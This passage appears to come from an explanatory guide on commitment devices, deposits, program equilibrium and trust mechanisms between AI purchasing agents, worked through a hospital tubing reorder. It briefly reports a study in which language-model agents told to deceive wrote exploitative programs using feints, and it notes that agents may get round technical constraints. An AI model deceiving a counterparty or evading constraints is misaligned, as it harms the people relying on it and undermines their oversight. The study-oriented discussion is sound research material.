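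Trials are still useful for finding honest mistakes. An agent with the wrong address for the equipment desk will fail on a small order as readily as on a large one. A trial also reveals more about motives if the group doesn't promise a larger order afterwards, since an opportunist has less to gain by waiting. The group needs some other protection for the $80,000 order. If the group would collect the deposit in 80 per cent of breaches, a deposit above $20,000 would remove the profit from substituting.

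### Promises that depend on each other

So far only the distributor has promised anything. Both sides may prefer a conditional commitment, in which each promises to cooperate if the other does. For example, the group could promise an accurate forecast if the distributor holds the stock it reserves, and the distributor could promise to hold the stock if the forecast is accurate.

Conditional promises may not settle what happens. Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, give the example of two people planning a holiday. If each says "I'll go if you go, and stay if you stay", both going and both staying fit what they said. If one instead wants to do the opposite of the other, no outcome fits. The two sides therefore need a rule for these cases, such as choosing the outcome that is better for both if there is one.

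They also need a reason to believe each other. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) showed that computer programs can have such a reason if they can read each other's code. His example is the prisoner's dilemma, which fits the forecast and the reserved stock. The group can send an accurate forecast (cooperate) or inflate it to secure extra stock (defect). The distributor can hold the stock (cooperate) or sell some of it to a higher bidder (defect). The table lists the group's payoff first.

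| | Distributor cooperates | Distributor defects |
|---|---|---|
| Group cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Group defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns each side 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. So if they choose once and separately, both defect and get 1, although both would get 3 by cooperating.

Suppose each side submits a program to choose for it, and each program can read the other's text. Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and defects otherwise.

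1. If both sides submit this program, the texts match, both programs cooperate and each side gets 3.
2. If the distributor submits anything else, the texts differ and the group's program defects.
3. The distributor then gets at most 1, so it has no reason to change its program. The same is true of the group.

This is a program equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own program. The programs only have to compare their texts, not predict or understand each other.

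Tennenholtz also proved that any outcome the players can produce is possible in a program equilibrium if it gives each player at least as much as the others could hold it to by acting against it, which is 1 in this game. Such outcomes can be unequal. For example, the group could always cooperate while the distributor defects half the time, for average payoffs of 1.5 to the group and 4 to the distributor. Both sides always defecting is also possible. The two organisations would still have to agree on which program to use.

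Requiring an exact match is fragile because one extra space in the distributor's text would make both programs defect. LaVictoire, Barasz and colleagues (2014) note that earlier constructions needed identical or nearly identical agents, and describe a class of agents that can cooperate without being so similar. FairBot, a program described in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), searches for a proof that the other program would cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one.

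Neither method would work on the supply agent as a whole, because it runs on a language model. But the two sides could apply Tennenholtz's idea to the short programs around their agents. The group's software could send the forecast only if an attestation shows that the distributor's stock-control program has the agreed hash. Requiring an exact match suits the group, which wants any altered version to fail.

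### Revealing private facts only to those who commit

Both sides know all the payoffs in Tennenholtz's game, but in a real shortage each side has private facts that would help them agree and that the other could exploit. Suppose the group has either two or ten days of tubing left. If it has ten, the distributor could serve a more urgent customer first. If it has two, it needs the next delivery, but a distributor that knew this could raise the price. The group therefore has a reason not to reveal how much tubing it has.

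*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies a similar problem using two countries on the verge of war. One country doesn't know whether the other's army is strong. The other could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences, which the first country could then attack. A strong country may therefore refuse inspection, and the two may fight a war that both would rather avoid.

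Their solution is a device that reveals a player's private facts only to players whose devices commit to reveal theirs and to follow an agreed plan. The device follows a plan that punishes any player whose device doesn't match. The hospital group's device would reveal its remaining stock only if the distributor's device revealed its stock and committed to the normal price.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could expect under the punishment. This includes every efficient outcome, meaning one that nobody can improve for one player without making another worse off. The proof depends on several assumptions:

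- A player can withhold a private fact but can't disclose a false one.
- Each device can respond to the others' devices, and it really governs what its player does.
- The players know their own private facts and agree on how likely each possible set of facts was at the start.
- All players can see the same trustworthy random signal, which lets them coordinate choices that involve chance.
- The players can punish one that deviates without revealing their own facts to it.

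They also show how programs could do this without an exact match. They build on a simple earlier program that cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5 per cent, and otherwise does whatever the other program would do against it. When two copies meet, each simulates the other, which simulates the first, and so on. After about 20 levels on average, one simulation cooperates outright and every level above copies it, so both cooperate. Against a program that always defects, this program defects 95 per cent of the time. The defector gets an average of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 5 = 1.2, less than the 3 it would get by cooperating.

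DiGiovanni and Clifton's own program adds disclosure of private facts, and a player can still gain slightly by deviating from it. If the probability of cooperating outright is 1 per cent, a player can expect to gain at most about 2 per cent of the largest payoff in the game.

Reading a program may reveal the private facts stored in it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest storing these facts separately from the decision-making code, or letting copies of the agents inspect each other inside a sealed system that deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out something it shouldn't. They state that neither today's AI systems nor human institutions have the transparency and ability to commit that their model requires.

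The hospital group can get part of the benefit from a neutral party. Both sides could report their stock to it, and it would tell them only whether the delivery can wait. They would have to trust it, though, and DiGiovanni and Clifton's devices are meant to remove the need for that trust.

### Tests with language models

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested how well language models can predict a program's behaviour from its code. The models read 239 programs that play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and predicted whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers had removed the comments and disguised the programs' names, and 84 per cent when they had scrambled every name in the code. Models did worse on programs that make random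 choices.

If an 88 per cent accuracy applied equally to both types of agent, a favourable reading would raise the hospital group's belief that an agent is cooperative from 0.7 to about 0.94. But the test covers only ten rounds, so a program that first defects in the eleventh would count as cooperative.

In a further experiment, agents running on the model Kimi K2 wrote new programs after reading their opponent's previous program. Some agents were told to use deception where it helped. They wrote more programs that tried to exploit the opponent, and only they made much use of feints, but they didn't substantially outperform their opponents. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated a population in which successful types spread, cooperative and deceptive agents could each become established in the prisoner's dilemma. In a more complex game about collecting coins, agents that maximised their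 own score took over. Each agent could see all of the other's code, which a distributor is unlikely to allow.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of supporting cooperation among language models told to maximise their own points in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. The percentages below show where the average result fell on a scale from everyone defecting (0%) to everyone cooperating (100%).

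| Arrangement | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | The players choose once | 7% |
| Reputation | Partners change each round, and players see records of past play | 23–32% |
| Repetition | The same players meet for an unknown number of rounds | 59% |
| Mediation | Players may let a mediator with a published plan choose for them | 70% |
| Contract | Players agree on payments that depend on what each one does | 80% |

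In theory, all of these arrangements except the first can support full cooperation, so the differences come largely from how the models used them. The contract resembles the distributor's deposit in making defection more expensive, which is encouraging for deposits, but the software in the experiment detected every action and always enforced the payments. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

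Wording matters too. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents cross a board of coloured squares, where each move used up a chip of the square's colour and each agent lacked one of the colours. Agents could promise to use their own chips for each other's later moves. Without a contract, they failed to keep 32 per cent of these promises on average, sometimes because they had run out of chips. The failure rate ranged from 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for Qwen-3-30B.

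On boards where each agent needed the other's help, both finished 61 per cent of the time without a contract, 79 per cent with a contract that software enforced automatically, and 46 per cent with a contract in ordinary language that another model interpreted at each move. Both kinds of contract typically covered too few squares, so the agents still had to make extra deals. They made fewer of these deals with the ordinary-language contracts, often reasoning that the contract already covered what they needed.

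Each model played only against a copy of itself, and most played each board once, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, the hospital group should write terms that ordinary software can check, and tell its purchasing agent what those terms leave out. It should also test the terms on its own kind of deal. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026), which simulates bank runs, debt refinancing and crowdfunding, reports that commitment mechanisms work better in some of these settings than in others.

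### Six bases of trust

Hu and Rong sort the ways in which one agent can come to rely on another into six kinds.

| Basis | What the group relies on | Example for the joint reorder | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | A credential, usually from a third party | A certificate naming the distributor | It may be out of date and says little about conduct |
| Claim | The agent's description of itself | "Asks before substituting" on the agent's card | Nobody has checked it |
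| Proof | Cryptographic evidence | An attestation of the program that controls releases | It covers only what someone can specify and verify |
| Stake | Money the distributor can lose | The $25,000 deposit | It needs someone to detect and judge breaches |
| Reputation | Other customers' experience | Ratings from other hospitals | False reviews, and good conduct that ends when the stakes rise |
| Constraint | Technical limits on what the agent can do | A block on releasing a different product code | It can stop useful actions, and agents may get round it |

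They conclude that no single basis is enough and recommend stronger protection as the possible harm increases. An agent that only reads public information needs little more than a claim and a credential. For small, reversible transactions, they add signed instructions and a small refundable deposit. For high-impact actions, they want proof at every transaction and a stake matched to the worst likely loss. Where lives are at risk, they add human approval, backup systems and limits that no agent can override. They would also put an agent on probation after a major update, so the group could ask for the full deposit again when the distributor changes its model.

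The recommendation to base high-impact actions on proof and stake comes from comparing designs, and Hu and Rong report no experiments. *CoopEval* found that contracts worked much better than reputation, which supports part of the recommendation, but it didn't test proof or a judge that makes mistakes.

Proof helps less than the recommendation suggests, because it can cover the program that controls releases but not the agent's own choices. Proof is valuable here mainly because that program is a constraint. Hu and Rong also call hard constraints non-negotiable for agents that run on language models in their own guidelines, so the group should put the block on releases in place first and use the deposit for the remaining loss.

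### Who can afford a deposit, and who decides

Hu and Rong acknowledge that high stakes favour wealthy participants. A distributor that gave 40 hospitals a $25,000 deposit each would need $1 million. If it can borrow at 8 per cent a year, each deposit costs it $500 a quarter. A smaller rival that borrows at 20 per cent would pay $1,250 a quarter for each deposit, so the group could end up choosing the distributor with the cheapest credit even if the rival's agent was more reliable.

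An insurer could provide the guarantee for a fee, which would be fairer if it were based on the agent's past performance. The group could also hold back 10 per cent of each payment until the fund reached $25,000, and keep its orders small until then. This would give a small distributor time to build up the deposit, but the group would have less protection early on.

A more serious difficulty is the need for a reliable judge. Suppose the judge orders payment after 85 per cent of real breaches but also in 5 per cent of quarters when the agent asked correctly. An honest distributor then loses $1,250 a quarter on average. The deterrent is also weaker, because the distributor might lose the deposit even if its agent behaves. Substituting raises the probability of losing it by only 80 percentage points, which adds $20,000 to the expected loss, no more than the opportunist gains.

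In general, a deposit *D* deters a gain *G* only if

(*d* − *e*)*D* > *G*,

where *d* is the probability of payment after a breach and *e* is the probability of payment without one. A larger deposit can make up for a poor judge, but it also makes each wrong decision more expensive for an honest distributor.

The two sides can make the judge's task easier by defining a breach narrowly, for example as delivery of a different product code without signed approval. The judge can usually check this from scans and receipts, whereas a finding of bad faith would require establishing the agent's intentions. The narrow definition misses a connector that was changed while the product code stayed the same, so the group should rely on inspection and reserve stock for that case.

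A payment also comes after the damage, so if the wrong tubing could leave a patient without treatment, no deposit makes the risk acceptable. The group should keep enough compatible tubing in reserve and require a person's approval before any change.

### Choosing terms for the joint reorder

The figures below show the terms available to the hospital group. The belief is the probability the group assigns to the agent asking first. Gains and losses are per quarter, except for the online seller, where they cover one small order.

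| Belief | Stakes | Available terms | Belief needed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Gain $10,000, lose $40,000 | None | 0.80 | Order separately |
| 0.96, after five clean shortages | Gain $10,000, lose $40,000 | None | 0.80 | Coordinate |
| 0.7 | Gain $10,000, lose $15,000 | $25,000 deposit that always pays out | 0.60 | Coordinate |
| 0.7 | Gain $10,000, lose $27,500 | The same deposit, paid after half of breaches | 0.73 | Order separately unless detection improves |
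| 0.7 | Gain $10,000, lose $25,000 | Escrow | 0.71 | Order separately or add another term |
| 0.7 | Gain $8,000, lose $12,000 | Intensive care left out | 0.60 | Coordinate for the other wards |
| 0.7 | Gain $9,000, lose $5,000 | Block on releasing a different code | 0.36 | Coordinate and inspect for changed parts |
| 0.4, for an unknown online seller | Gain $1,000, lose $500 | Small order, escrow and reserve stock | 0.33 | Place this order, but don't treat success as proof of type |
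| Any | Possible harm to a patient | Deposit only | None is enough | Don't proceed without human approval and compatible reserve stock |
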